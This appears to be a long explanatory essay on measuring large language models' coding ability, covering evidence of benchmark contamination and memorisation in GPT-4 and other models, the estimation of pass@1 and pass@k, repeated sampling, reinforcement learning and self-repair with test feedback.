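If GPT-4 was recalling solutions, it should have done better on problems with more copies in its training data. Roberts and colleagues tested this on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They had no access to the training data, so they counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public GitHub repositories that mention Codeforces. GPT-4 wrote one program per problem, and the researchers recorded the share of tests it passed.

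They then fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the other fixed. If p is the chance of passing a test, the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × difficulty + c × ln(GitHub mentions)

with separate values of a, b and c before and after the cutoff. The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds of passing. One log unit of GitHub mentions means about 2.7 times as many mentions, and each log unit multiplies the odds by e^c. The estimates of e^c, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

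| Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.045 (1.039 to 1.051) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.025 (1.019 to 1.031) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |

GPT-4's odds of passing a test therefore rose by 4.5% per log unit before the cutoff and by 0% after it. If the earlier rise had occurred because popular problems were clearer or easier than others with the same rating, GPT-4 should have done better on popular new problems too.

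The two intervals for GPT-3.5 overlap, so its result is less clear. In the slides for their conference talk on *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2024) conclude that contamination occurred only if the two periods differ significantly. They reach that conclusion for GPT-4 on Codeforces, but not for GPT-3.5.

The intervals are probably too narrow, because the regression treats every test as independent evidence. Some problems have more than 500 tests, and a program with a basic mistake will fail most of them. If the true uncertainty were three times as large, the difference between GPT-4's two estimates would no longer be significant at the 5% level. Each problem has only a few example tests, so using those alone reduces this overcounting. The estimates were then 1.044 before the cutoff and 0.998 after it, a difference of about 2.3 standard errors. The pattern remains,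 but it is far less certain than the main intervals imply.

Roberts and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the title of each problem, giving it only the name of the site and the problem's number. Its success was unrelated to how often the problem was mentioned on GitHub, both before and after the cutoff. This counts against the simple explanation that more copies on GitHub lead to better recall of everything about a problem. GPT-4 may have learned the titles from Codeforces itself, which lists each one regardless of the problem's popularity.

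### Signs of skill after the cutoff

Harder problems lowered GPT-4's odds of passing a test in both periods. The published coefficients give sensible pass rates if difficulty enters the formula as the natural logarithm of the Codeforces rating. On that reading, doubling the rating divided the odds by 5.6 before the cutoff and by 3.0 after it. For a problem with one GitHub mention, the formula then gives these shares of tests passed:

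| Difficulty rating | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 800 (easiest) | 71% | 47% |
| 1,600 | 30% | 23% |
| 3,500 (hardest) | 6% | 8% |

GPT-4 does better on easier problems, even among those published after its training cutoff. Roberts and colleagues take this as a sign that its results do not depend on memorisation alone. A model with no skill would presumably do equally badly on easy and hard problems.

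This is modest evidence of skill, though. The link between difficulty and GPT-4's results after the cutoff comes from the hidden tests, which the researchers could obtain for only 811 of the 1,378 newer problems. On the example tests alone, difficulty had no significant effect after the cutoff. Incorrect programs can also pass some tests by luck. On an older yes-or-no problem rated 2,500, GPT-4's incorrect program passed 42% of the tests. Complete solutions are better evidence. In Arefin and colleagues' test, GPT-4 solved 19 of 29 new easy LeetCode problems.

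### How much of the fall can GitHub copies explain?

A 4.5% increase in the odds per log unit of GitHub mentions is tiny compared with the fall on easy problems. In Huang and colleagues' test, GPT-4's odds of solving an easy problem fell roughly 33-fold, from 0.814 / 0.186 = 4.38 before the cutoff to 0.117 / 0.883 = 0.13 after it. A problem with a thousand times as many GitHub mentions as another has only 36% better odds of being solved (1.045^6.9). Matching the 33-fold fall would take about 79 log units, which is far more copies than could exist.

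The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in scoring and in problem difficulty. Huang and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if the program passed every test, and the 33-fold figure covers only easy problems. Roberts and colleagues gave credit for each test passed and included problems of every difficulty.

A fairer comparison uses the overall pass rates in the revised version of *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, where Roberts, Thakur and colleagues report that GPT-4's pass rate fell from 37% to 16%. The odds of passing fell about threefold, and matching that fall would still take 26 log units, or more than a hundred billion times as many mentions.

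So differences in the number of GitHub mentions explain very little of the fall, but recall may still explain more of it. The regression compares old problems with one another, and nearly all of them may have been in the training data. If GPT-4 needs only a handful of copies to store a solution, a problem with 1,000 copies would have little advantage over one with 20. Both would have a large advantage over a problem with none, but the regression can't measure that advantage.

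The count is also a poor measure of what was in GPT-4's training data. Codeforces publishes contestants' solutions, so a problem with few mentions on GitHub may still have had many solutions in that data. The researchers counted in July 2023, so their count includes mentions added after the cutoff. Random errors like these tend to make an estimated effect smaller than the true one. The 4.5% is therefore evidence of recall, but it doesn't measure how much recall contributed.

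### Answers without working

Project Euler tests recall more directly, because Roberts and colleagues had GPT-4 answer without writing a program. Most of the puzzles need far more arithmetic than a model can do in a short reply. In their talk, the researchers argue that any success on this test makes them fairly sure that memorisation occurred. That is reasonable for the harder puzzles but a little too strong for some of the early ones, which can be solved with a short formula.

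GitHub mentions had a much larger effect on Project Euler than on Codeforces. Each log unit of mentions raised GPT-4's odds of a correct answer by 47.8% on the 765 puzzles from before the cutoff, so ten times as many mentions meant about 2.5 times the odds. The same tenfold increase raised the odds by only 11% on Codeforces. This difference would be expected if recall were almost the only way to succeed on Project Euler but one of two ways on Codeforces.

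GPT-4 solved none of the newer Project Euler puzzles, so the researchers could not check whether popularity still helped after the cutoff. This leaves the Project Euler result without the control that makes the Codeforces result persuasive.

Roberts and colleagues were following up a blog post by Chris Cundy, *GPT-4 memorizes Project Euler numerical solutions* (2023), which reported that GPT-4 could recall answers to these puzzles. This makes recall of contest solutions more plausible, but it is not direct evidence of it, because a stored number is simpler than a stored program.

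### Models with different cutoffs

If problems had simply become harder, every model's score should have fallen at about the same time. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses dated contest problems, so researchers can check this by comparing each model's scores on problems from different months. The first version has 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024: 235 from LeetCode, 267 from AtCoder (a Japanese contest site) and 9 from Codeforces. A model writes ten programs for each problem, and its first-attempt score is the average share that pass every test.

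On LeetCode, scores fell at different dates:

- DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter model did much worse on problems from after August 2023. DeepSeek released it that September. The base version went from about 60% on May's problems to about 0% on September's.
- GPT-4o's score dropped on problems from about November 2023, its official cutoff.
- Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

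GPT-4 Turbo is a useful control. Its training cutoff was April 2023, so all the LiveCodeBench problems were new to it, and its score did not change drastically from month to month. If LeetCode's problems had become much harder in the autumn of 2023, its score should have fallen too.

LeetCode does not publish its hidden tests, so Jain and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write programs that generate test inputs. For some newer problems, they also added inputs on which LeetCode's grader had rejected a program. These additions could make newer problems harder to pass, but they would affect all models alike, so comparing models also helps control for this change.

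Scores fell mainly on LeetCode, while all the models' scores on AtCoder stayed fairly stable. One possible reason is that people post more solutions to LeetCode problems, but the researchers did not test this.

The monthly figures are noisy. The later version of *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) plots scores over two-month periods with about 40 LeetCode problems each. With a success rate near 50%, the margin of error on each score is about 15 points either way. DeepSeek's drop is far too large to be chance, but a drop the size of Codestral's would mean little if it were not based on larger samples.

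The results for Claude 3, whose cutoff was August 2023, are unclear and so are poor evidence for either side. The first version of the paper found no drastic change in the model's scores. The later version reports a stark drop after April 2024 in one place and no significant variation in another.

LiveCodeBench can't show the fall in the original GPT-4's scores after its September 2021 cutoff, because all the benchmark's problems date from well after then. It offers only indirect evidence about GPT-4, because other models' scores fell near their own cutoff or release dates.

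### The same problems in different programming languages

Another way to control for difficulty is to keep the problems the same and change the programming language. *Perish or Flourish?* (Lang, Lang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 721 LeetCode problems from 2021 to 2025, with one program per problem in each of four languages. Its score fell from 52.0% before the cutoff to 32.8% after it in Java, and from 35.8% to 21.6% in Scala. In Haskell and OCaml, the score stayed low and stable.

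Harder problems should lower the score in every language, while memorisation should help most in languages with many solutions online. LeetCode provides no starter code for Haskell or OCaml, so the researchers had to write their own. Far fewer people are therefore likely to have posted LeetCode solutions in those languages.

The benefit was limited to Java and Scala, which also suggests that GPT-4o was recalling code in a particular language. If it had remembered the method for solving a problem, it could presumably have used that method in Haskell too.

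The Scala figures can't be averages over all the problems before and after the cutoff, because GPT-4o's overall Scala score, 38.8%, is higher than both. They probably compare two of the six periods into which the researchers divided the problems, and the choice of periods could exaggerate the fall.

A fall is also harder to detect in a language where the model already does badly. GPT-4o solved 27.2% of the problems in Haskell, and about a fifth of its Haskell programs did not compile. If its score had fallen by the same proportion as in Java, the drop would have been about ten points. With around 120 problems per period, that is less than two standard errors, so a real fall in Haskell could have gone unnoticed. OCaml is better evidence because GPT-4o's overall score there was 36.2%, close to its score in Scala.

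### School arithmetic as counter-evidence

GPT models don't always do worse on new problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) hired people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems from 2021. They called their set GSM1k and kept it private.

The researchers matched difficulty more carefully than anyone has with contest problems. They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. People asked to pick out the one new problem among four old ones succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

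Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, but GPT models showed little or no difference. This counts against a general claim that GPT-4's scores on public tests come from memorisation. A model can train on public problems and still solve new ones of the same kind.

However, it is weak evidence about Codeforces. Under the formula above, recall adds (1 − s)m to a score, so it can add very little when s is high. A model that can solve 95% of school arithmetic problems unaided would gain only five points from memorising every answer. On easy Codeforces problems, where s was about 12%, recall could add up to 88 points. GPT-4 could therefore have memorised the same share of answers in both cases and shown a large fall only on Codeforces.

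Zhang and colleagues similarly think that the strongest models had probably learned to reason well enough that it no longer mattered whether they had seen the problems, although those models' developers may also have been more careful about contamination. Even the models whose scores fell most could solve many of the new problems, so they too combined memorisation with skill.

### What could still mislead

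The age of the problems, rather than memorisation, could explain Roberts and colleagues' GitHub result. A problem from 2012 has had longer to collect mentions than one from 2020, and it may also be easier than its rating suggests. The regression adjusts for difficulty ratings but not for release dates within each period. The older set covers more than a decade and the newer one less than two years, so age could produce a link between GitHub mentions and GPT-4's success before the cutoff and almost none after it. Adding release dates to the regression would help to settle this.

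The mix of difficulties may also have changed. Roberts and colleagues found no significant change using a chi-squared test, a standard check for a difference between two distributions, but they appear to have used the share of problems in each group instead of the number, which the test requires. If their shares add up to 1, the statistic of 0.073 should be multiplied by the 1,378 newer problems. That gives about 100, well above the 7.8 threshold for significance. In their talk, the researchers accept that Codeforces has changed in many ways that are hard to separate. A change in the mix would affect the overall fall from 37% to 16%, but would have much less effect on the falls that Huang and colleagues found within each band of difficulty.

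Changes in the tests could have pushed the scores in either direction. The researchers had hidden tests for 92% of the older problems but only 59% of the newer ones. They also left out the longest tests, which Codeforces shortens on its pages, so programs that are too slow could still get full marks. Two of the GPT-4 programs they print got full marks on new problems rated 2,000 and 2,800 by checking every possible pair or range, which would probably be too slow for the real tests. Missing tests make a problem easier to pass, so this would have made the fall look smaller.

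The format of the tests may have had the opposite effect. Newer Codeforces problems often put several separate cases into one test, and a program must get all of them right. The paper prints eight of GPT-4's programs for old problems and eight for new ones. Four of the new problems and none of the old ones use this format. For one of those four, GPT-4 copied the five example cases into its program instead of reading the input.

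A correct program passes a test however many cases it contains, but a partly correct program is less likely to pass a test with more cases. If it has an independent 80% chance of getting each case right, it passes 80% of one-case tests but only 33% of five-case tests. This could explain part of the fall in the share of tests passed. It has much less effect on the share of problems solved completely, which fell even more sharply.

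The cleanest experiment would be to train two copies of the same model, with a set of problems and their solutions in only one copy's training data, and compare their scores on those problems. Researchers have done this with smaller models, but only OpenAI could have done it with GPT-4.

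## What does a first-attempt score measure, and what do more attempts add?

A first-attempt score doesn't show whether the model solves the same problems every time or gets lucky on different ones. On unseen easy Codeforces problems, GPT-4 mostly solved the same ones. It could solve about one in ten fairly reliably, and four extra attempts roughly doubled the share it solved at least once.

### Estimating pass@1 and pass@k

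Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different program each time. If one program has a chance p of passing the hidden tests, the chance that at least one of k independent programs passes is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@1 is simply p. A benchmark score is the average of these chances over all its problems, and the average pass@1 is the first-attempt score.

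Testers can't observe p, so they have to estimate pass@k. The simplest way is to generate k programs and check whether any of them passes. This is right on average but noisy, because each problem gives only a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues instead generated n programs per problem (200 in their Codex tests) and counted the number c that passed. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n − c, k) of those choices contain only failures. Their estimate is therefore

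1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Suppose a model writes ten programs, two of them pass, and the tester wants pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten programs, and 56 of them include only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 77.8%. Putting the observed success rate of 2/10 into the first formula gives a lower figure, 1 − 0.8^5 = 67.2%, because this is equivalent to putting each program back before drawing the next, so the same failure can count twice.

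The shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. The estimate from Chen and colleagues is right on average for any n, because it averages over every possible choice of k programs, and each choice is a set of k independent attempts that all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. If p is 20%, the true pass@5 is 67.2%. Over many tests of ten programs each, their estimate would average 67.2% and the shortcut 59.4%. The shortcut's 67.2% in the example would be correct only if p were exactly 20%, and we can't know that from two successes in ten programs.

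When k is 1, the estimate reduces to c/n, the share of all programs that pass, which is how LiveCodeBench calculates its first-attempt scores.

Scores also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. For a mid-sized version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Individual programs are a little worse at a higher temperature, but they vary more, so a large set is more likely to include a correct one.

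### Why pass@1 doesn't determine pass@k

Two models with the same first-attempt score can behave very differently over five attempts. Suppose one has an even chance on every problem, and the other always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest:

| | Even chance on every problem | Always solves the same half |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by a single program | 50% | 50% |
| Solved at least once in five | 96.9% | 50% |
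| Solved all five times | 3.1% | 50% |

For a given pass@1, pass@k is highest when every problem has the same chance of success. It is lowest when the model solves each problem either always or never, because more attempts then add nothing.

The bottom row measures reliability, which matters most to someone who receives one program and can't easily check it. The middle row matters more to someone who can test every program and discard the failures.

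### GPT-4's five attempts on unseen problems

*Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on a large set of Codeforces problems, with one program per problem at temperature 0 and another five at temperature 0.7. On unseen easy problems, pass@1 was 11.7% with the single program and a similar 10.5% with the five. If GPT-4 had a 10.5% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would have solved 42.7% of them at least once in five attempts. It actually solved 20.1%, so its successes were concentrated in a small share of the problems.

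Huang and colleagues also give the shares that GPT-4 solved at least twice (11.8%) and at least three times (9.4%). The percentages fit a set of 448 problems, which makes it possible to recover the counts:

| Correct programs out of five | Problems, if all had equal chances | Actual problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 257 | 358 |
| One | 151 | 37 |
| Two | 36 | 11 |
| Three or more | 4 | 42 |

GPT-4 solved 42 problems in at least three of five attempts, about ten times as many as we would expect if it were equally likely to solve every problem. Those 42 problems account for 177 of its 236 correct programs, an average of more than four out of five per problem. It solved between 9 and 25 problems (2.0% to 5.6% of the full set) on all five attempts. The published figures don't allow a more exact count.

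This makes the low first-attempt score somewhat better evidence of skill. GPT-4 could usually solve about a tenth of the new problems and almost never solved most of the others. If its successes had been scattered thinly across the problems, they might have looked like lucky guesses. The easy band covers difficulty ratings from 800 to 1,100, so the reliable successes may have been mostly at the bottom of that range, but Huang and colleagues don't break the five-sample results down further.

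### Did sampling help on unseen problems?

With one sampled program per problem, GPT-4 solved 9.4% of the unseen easy problems, and with five it solved 20.1%. The share solved rose from zero to 3.1% on medium problems and from zero to 0.9% on hard ones. Huang and colleagues report the 10.7-point gain on easy problems in their main text, but they write in a figure caption that random sampling "offers no assistance for unseen problems". That is nearly right for medium problems, the only ones the figure shows, but too strong for easy ones.

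Extra attempts helped much more on old problems. GPT-4's pass@1 on old easy problems was 78.1%, and it solved 94.0% of them at least once in five attempts. The extra attempts therefore removed 73% of its failures on these problems, but only 11% of its failures on new ones.

Five attempts per problem are too few to show how many unseen medium problems GPT-4 could solve with more attempts. It solved 3.06% of them within five attempts, and its pass@1 was a fifth of that, 0.61%, so it must have solved each of those problems exactly once. If GPT-4 had a 0.61% chance of solving every medium problem on each attempt, it would solve about 46% of them in a hundred attempts. If it could solve only the problems it had already solved, a hundred attempts would still solve about 3%.

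### Finding the correct program

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k generated programs is correct, even if nobody could tell which one. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of an oracle that knows the hidden tests and picks the best program. It therefore measures whether the model can produce a correct program within k attempts. A user who has to choose one program without those tests may get a correct one much less often. In a Codeforces contest, the site checks each submission, so OpenAI did not need another way to choose among its ten attempts per problem.

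The gap between one attempt and many can be large. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions, on HumanEval problems. It solved 37.7% of them with one program each, and 77.5% with 100 programs each and an oracle that picked a correct one if there was one. When the researchers instead picked the program to which the model had given the highest average probability per token, the score rose to only 44.5%, about a sixth of the possible gain.

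Example tests are a better filter when a problem includes them. On the contest-level problems in APPS, a random program from Codex was correct 0.02% of the time. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 programs per problem and kept those that passed the three example tests. A random program from this group was correct 3.04% of the time, which is close to the maximum possible, since at least one of the 1,000 programs was correct for 3.23% of the problems. However, weak hidden tests in APPS may have let some wrong programs through.

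Example tests would probably have worked well for choosing among GPT-4's programs too. On problems from 2022 and 2023, about 90% of its failures came on the first test, which normally contains the examples. Suppose one of five programs is correct and each of the other four has a 10% chance of passing the examples. A random choice among the programs that pass would then be correct 82% of the time. Applying this calculation to the counts above suggests that GPT-4 could have submitted a correct program for about 18% of the unseen easy problems, up from 10.5%. The estimate is rough because the 90% figure covers all difficulty levels and wrong programs for the same problem often share a mistake.

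A weak filter becomes a bigger problem as the number of attempts grows. If a model has a 1% chance on each attempt of writing a correct program and a 2% chance of writing a wrong one that passes the filter, the first program to pass will be wrong two times in three, no matter how many programs the model generates.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this effect in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They used HumanEval's original tests to select programs and a much larger set of tests to check whether those programs were correct. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the original tests but were wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, several of them could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. When the researchers also penalized each wrong program that passed the original tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For a weak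 model it could be zero, if the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the benefit of a correct one. Much of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests, so it should be smaller where the tests are thorough.

### Hundreds or thousands of attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested models with many more attempts per problem. They found that "coverage", the share of problems solved at least once, often kept rising up to 10,000 attempts. For code, coverage is the same as pass@k. On CodeContests, Google's small Gemma-2B model scored 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, an increase of more than 300 times. If the model had been equally likely to solve every problem, its score with 10,000 attempts would have been about 86%. As with GPT-4, the chance of solving most problems was much lower than the average suggests.

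On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs that a model has to fix by editing a project's code, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. The comparison favours the 250 attempts, because a bug counted as fixed if any one of them passed the scoring tests. A developer with an open bug often has no test that can be used to pick out the right fix.

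Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with GPT-4o fixed 24.0% for $39. But the DeepSeek result again relied on the hidden tests to find the right attempt.

The benefit of extra attempts depends heavily on how answers are checked. Brown and colleagues tested this by giving mathematics problems to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Judged against the answer key, at least one of 100 samples was correct for 82.9% of the problems, and at least one of 10,000 was correct for 98.4%. Without the key, the researchers chose an answer by majority vote or with a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. The best of these methods solved 40.5% of the problems with 100 samples and 41.4% with 10,000. Majority voting misses rare correct answers because it picks the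 most common answer.

The tests can be unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could pass a fix on one run and fail it on another. Their results were similar without these problems. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems they checked had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. A model with thousands of attempts has more chances to pass by luck, and on problems like those 35, whether a correct program passes may also depend on luck.

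### Does reinforcement learning extend a model's reach?

Many of GPT-4's successors had a further stage of training called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This can raise pass@1 by teaching the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or by making it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

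Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mainly improves reliability. They used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, on mathematics problems. On problems outside the training set, the share it solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, but the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Across several models, the trained version beat the original with few attempts but fell behind with many. By contrast, training on worked solutions from a stronger model improved scores at every number of attempts.

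The pattern also appeared on LiveCodeBench, where guessing is less of a concern because a program has to pass every test. Yue and colleagues list which problems each model solved in a range of about 50. The original model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those plus one other. That difference could easily be chance, so the list adds little to their broader results.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports the opposite for code. After reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model from Nvidia solved over ten more problems on each of two sets from LiveCodeBench, including hard ones that its starting model had failed in 128 attempts. The starting model may have had a small chance of solving those hard problems, since a model with a 1% chance per attempt fails 128 times in a row 28% of the time. But the training at least raised very low chances of success to practical levels.

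*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) replies to Yue and colleagues by proposing a different measure, which gives credit only when both the reasoning and the answer are correct. It finds evidence that the training does promote correct reasoning. Checking the reasoning matters more in mathematics than in code, because a model with hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem may guess the right number.

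Another reply is that a fall in pass@256 can hide real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a model with a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem is almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied. In their mathematics experiments, extending training from five passes through the data to twenty raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

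They also found that some problems the original model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, though a larger number stopped being solvable. Some of those gains could be luck, because the original model might have solved a few of them in another 256 attempts. Their stronger evidence is that training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult tests.

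Ordinary reinforcement learning helps little with such problems, because if every attempt fails there is no success to reinforce. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this by adding a few worked solutions from a teacher model for problems at the edge of the trained model's ability. Their method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three mathematics tests, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This is compatible with what Yue and colleagues found about learning from a stronger model, because the method includes a teacher.

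The loss of variety may also be partly avoidable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that using the trained model's choices at about 4% of positions in a text, and the original model's everywhere else, recovered 90.5% of the accuracy gain. This mixture had a higher pass@256 than the trained model alone.

The dispute remains open. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the outcome depends on how close the original model is to solving the task. Results for coding agents, which work through a task in many steps, also vary with the test. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 35.2% to 43.0% on 270 bug reports kept out of training, and pass@8 from 51.1% to 60.7%. Yue and colleagues also found gains at small numbers of attempts, so this result is consistent with theirs. On SWE-bench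 Pro, a separate set of 731 tasks, pass@1 rose from 15.7% to 20.2% and pass@8 only from 19.6% to 22.8%, so most of the improvement was in reliability.

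## Did running the code and revising it help GPT-4 on unseen problems?

Revising its code helped GPT-4 on unseen problems when it had test results to work from. In the fullest experiment, GPT-4 solved 26.9% of new Codeforces problems with a single call, and 47.5% when it could revise its programs in response to criticism based on test results. Revising took more calls, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. A few sentences from a person explaining how to solve the problem helped much more, raising the score to 74.5% without any revision.

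### How revision differs from repeated sampling

*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) describes an automated loop in which a script runs the model's program on a test, puts any failure message into a new prompt, and sends that prompt to the model. For a contest problem, the loop goes like this:

1. The model writes a program from the problem statement.
2. A script runs the program on the example tests.
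3. If a test fails, the script shows the model the failed program, the input, the expected output and the actual output.
4. The model writes a revised program, and the script returns to step 2 until the program passes or the attempt budget runs out.

Some systems add a step before the revision, in which a model or a person explains in words why the program failed.

In repeated sampling, every program starts from the same prompt, so earlier failures don't affect later attempts. Revision can fix a mistake that fresh attempts would repeat, such as a misreading of the output format. But a model revising a failed program may keep patching a method that can't work, when a fresh attempt might have used a different one.

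The choice of tests also matters. A contestant can run the example tests, but a loop that runs the hidden tests gets information that no contestant has, including when to stop.

Published scores don't always separate revised programs from first attempts. *Reflexion* (Shinn and Berman, 2023) reports 91% "pass@1" on HumanEval, compared with 80% for GPT-4, for a system that comments on the feedback it receives, stores the comments and uses them in later trials. Calling this "pass@1" is defensible if the system submits only one final program to the hidden tests, but 91% is not a first-attempt score in the usual sense. HumanEval was also public before GPT-4's cutoff, so the result doesn't show how well revision works on unseen problems.

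### GPT-4's gain at an equal budget

A revising system should be compared with a system that makes the same number of fresh attempts. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, made this comparison for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 300 problems from APPS. GPT-4 first wrote several programs independently. For each one that failed, it then wrote one or more explanations of the failure, each with a repaired program. The researchers counted every program towards the budget:

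total programs = initial programs + initial programs × repairs for each

With ten initial programs and one repair for each (20 in total), GPT-4's pass rate was 1.05 times its rate with 20 fresh programs and no repairs. With two initial programs and ten repairs for each (22 in total), it was 0.97 times the rate with 22 fresh programs. The largest relative gain in any setting was 8%, which would raise a pass rate of 50% to 54%. There was little or no gain when the total number of programs was small.

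GPT-4 therefore did better when it used more of its budget to write different initial programs and less to repeatedly repair the same one. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger set of initial programs is more likely to include one that is close to correct.

Counting programs slightly favours repair because it leaves out the tokens used to write the explanations. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison counting tokens instead and found broadly the same pattern. Repair looked somewhat less useful when they simulated a chatbot user who works on one program at a time and starts again after several failed repairs.

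This is good evidence that GPT-4 gained only modestly from repair at an equal budget, but it is not evidence about unseen problems, because APPS dates from 2021 and GPT-4 may have trained on it. The researchers also ran the full set of tests during the loop. Both methods had this advantage, so the comparison is fair, but a contestant with only the example tests might see a different gain.

### Explanations from people

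Olausson and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4's explanations were holding it back. They took 40 of its failed programs, two for each of 20 problems, and recruited 15 graduate students and a machine learning engineer to explain what was wrong. Each program received two explanations from people and two from GPT-4. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs for each explanation. The share of repairs that passed was:

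| Difficulty | GPT-4's explanations | People's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

The overall rates are high because 14 of the 20 problems were introductory. The main experiment used a harder mix of problems, and only 10.8% of GPT-4's repairs passed in it.

The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 from people. People suggested large changes to a program slightly more often (23 times against 18), while GPT-4 suggested small ones more often. Only two of the people's explanations contained code or pseudocode, so GPT-4 wasn't simply copying a solution from them.

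A correct diagnosis can matter a lot, as the results for individual programs show. GPT-4 failed to repair 16 of the 40 programs in 50 tries with its own explanations, but it repaired seven of those 16 at least once with people's explanations. The reverse happened with only one program, which GPT-4 repaired four times with its own explanations and never with a person's.

The participants saw the error message and two of GPT-4's explanations before they wrote their own, and they could run code and search online. The experiment therefore measures the value of better explanations, but it doesn't compare an unaided person with an unaided model.

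### Revision on new Codeforces problems

Josifoski and colleagues tested revision on 68 Codeforces problems from before GPT-4's September 2021 training cutoff and 68 from after it. During revision, they ran the code only on the example tests, as a contestant could. They then checked the final programs against hidden tests, using either the websites' own judging systems or copies of the tests.

The study used four kinds of feedback. The simplest was a fixed prompt to reconsider the program, without test results. In the second, a separate GPT-4 call criticised the program, also without test results. The third gave GPT-4 the test results directly. In the fourth, the
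critic received the test results and explained the failure to the GPT-4 call that wrote the code.

The researchers also tried a plan before the code. In one version GPT-4 wrote the plan. In another, they took a short description of the solution from the editorial that Codeforces publishes after each contest, and gave it to GPT-4 as a plan written by a person. The solve rates were:

| Method | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
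|---|---|---|
| One call | 71.8% ± 11.0 | 26.9% ± 11.0 |
| Request to reconsider | 81.1% ± 9.7 | 26.9% ± 10.6 |
| Criticism without test results | 76.6% ± 10.5 | 36.5% ± 11.8 |
| Test results | 84.5% ± 8.6 | 34.8% ± 11.6 |
| Criticism based on test results | 84.4% ± 8.9 | 47.5% ± 12.1 |
| GPT-4's plan, then code | 70.2% ± 11.0 | 34.9% ± 11.6 |
| Human plan, then code | 82.8% ± 9.4 | 74.5% ± 10.7 |
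| Human plan, then code with criticism based on test results | 94.8% ± 5.2 | 80.8% ± 9.5 |

The margins are 95% intervals. Josifoski and colleagues print them beside the change from the one-call score, but they are about the size expected for the solve rates. For example, a solve rate of 94.8% on 68 problems has a margin of about 1.96 × √(0.948 × 0.052 / 68), or 5.3 points, close to the 5.2 in the last row.

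Asking GPT-4 to reconsider without test results did not help it solve more of the new problems. Criticism based on test results raised the number solved from about 18 to about 32. This 20.6-point gain is unlikely to be chance, because its margin of error would be only about 16 points even if the two scores came from separate sets of problems. The gains from test results alone and from criticism alone are much less certain, since each is only five to seven problems.

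Combining test results with a critique worked best, perhaps because a failed test shows that a program is wrong but not why. The wrong output gives the critic something specific to explain, whereas without test results it may report a fault that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

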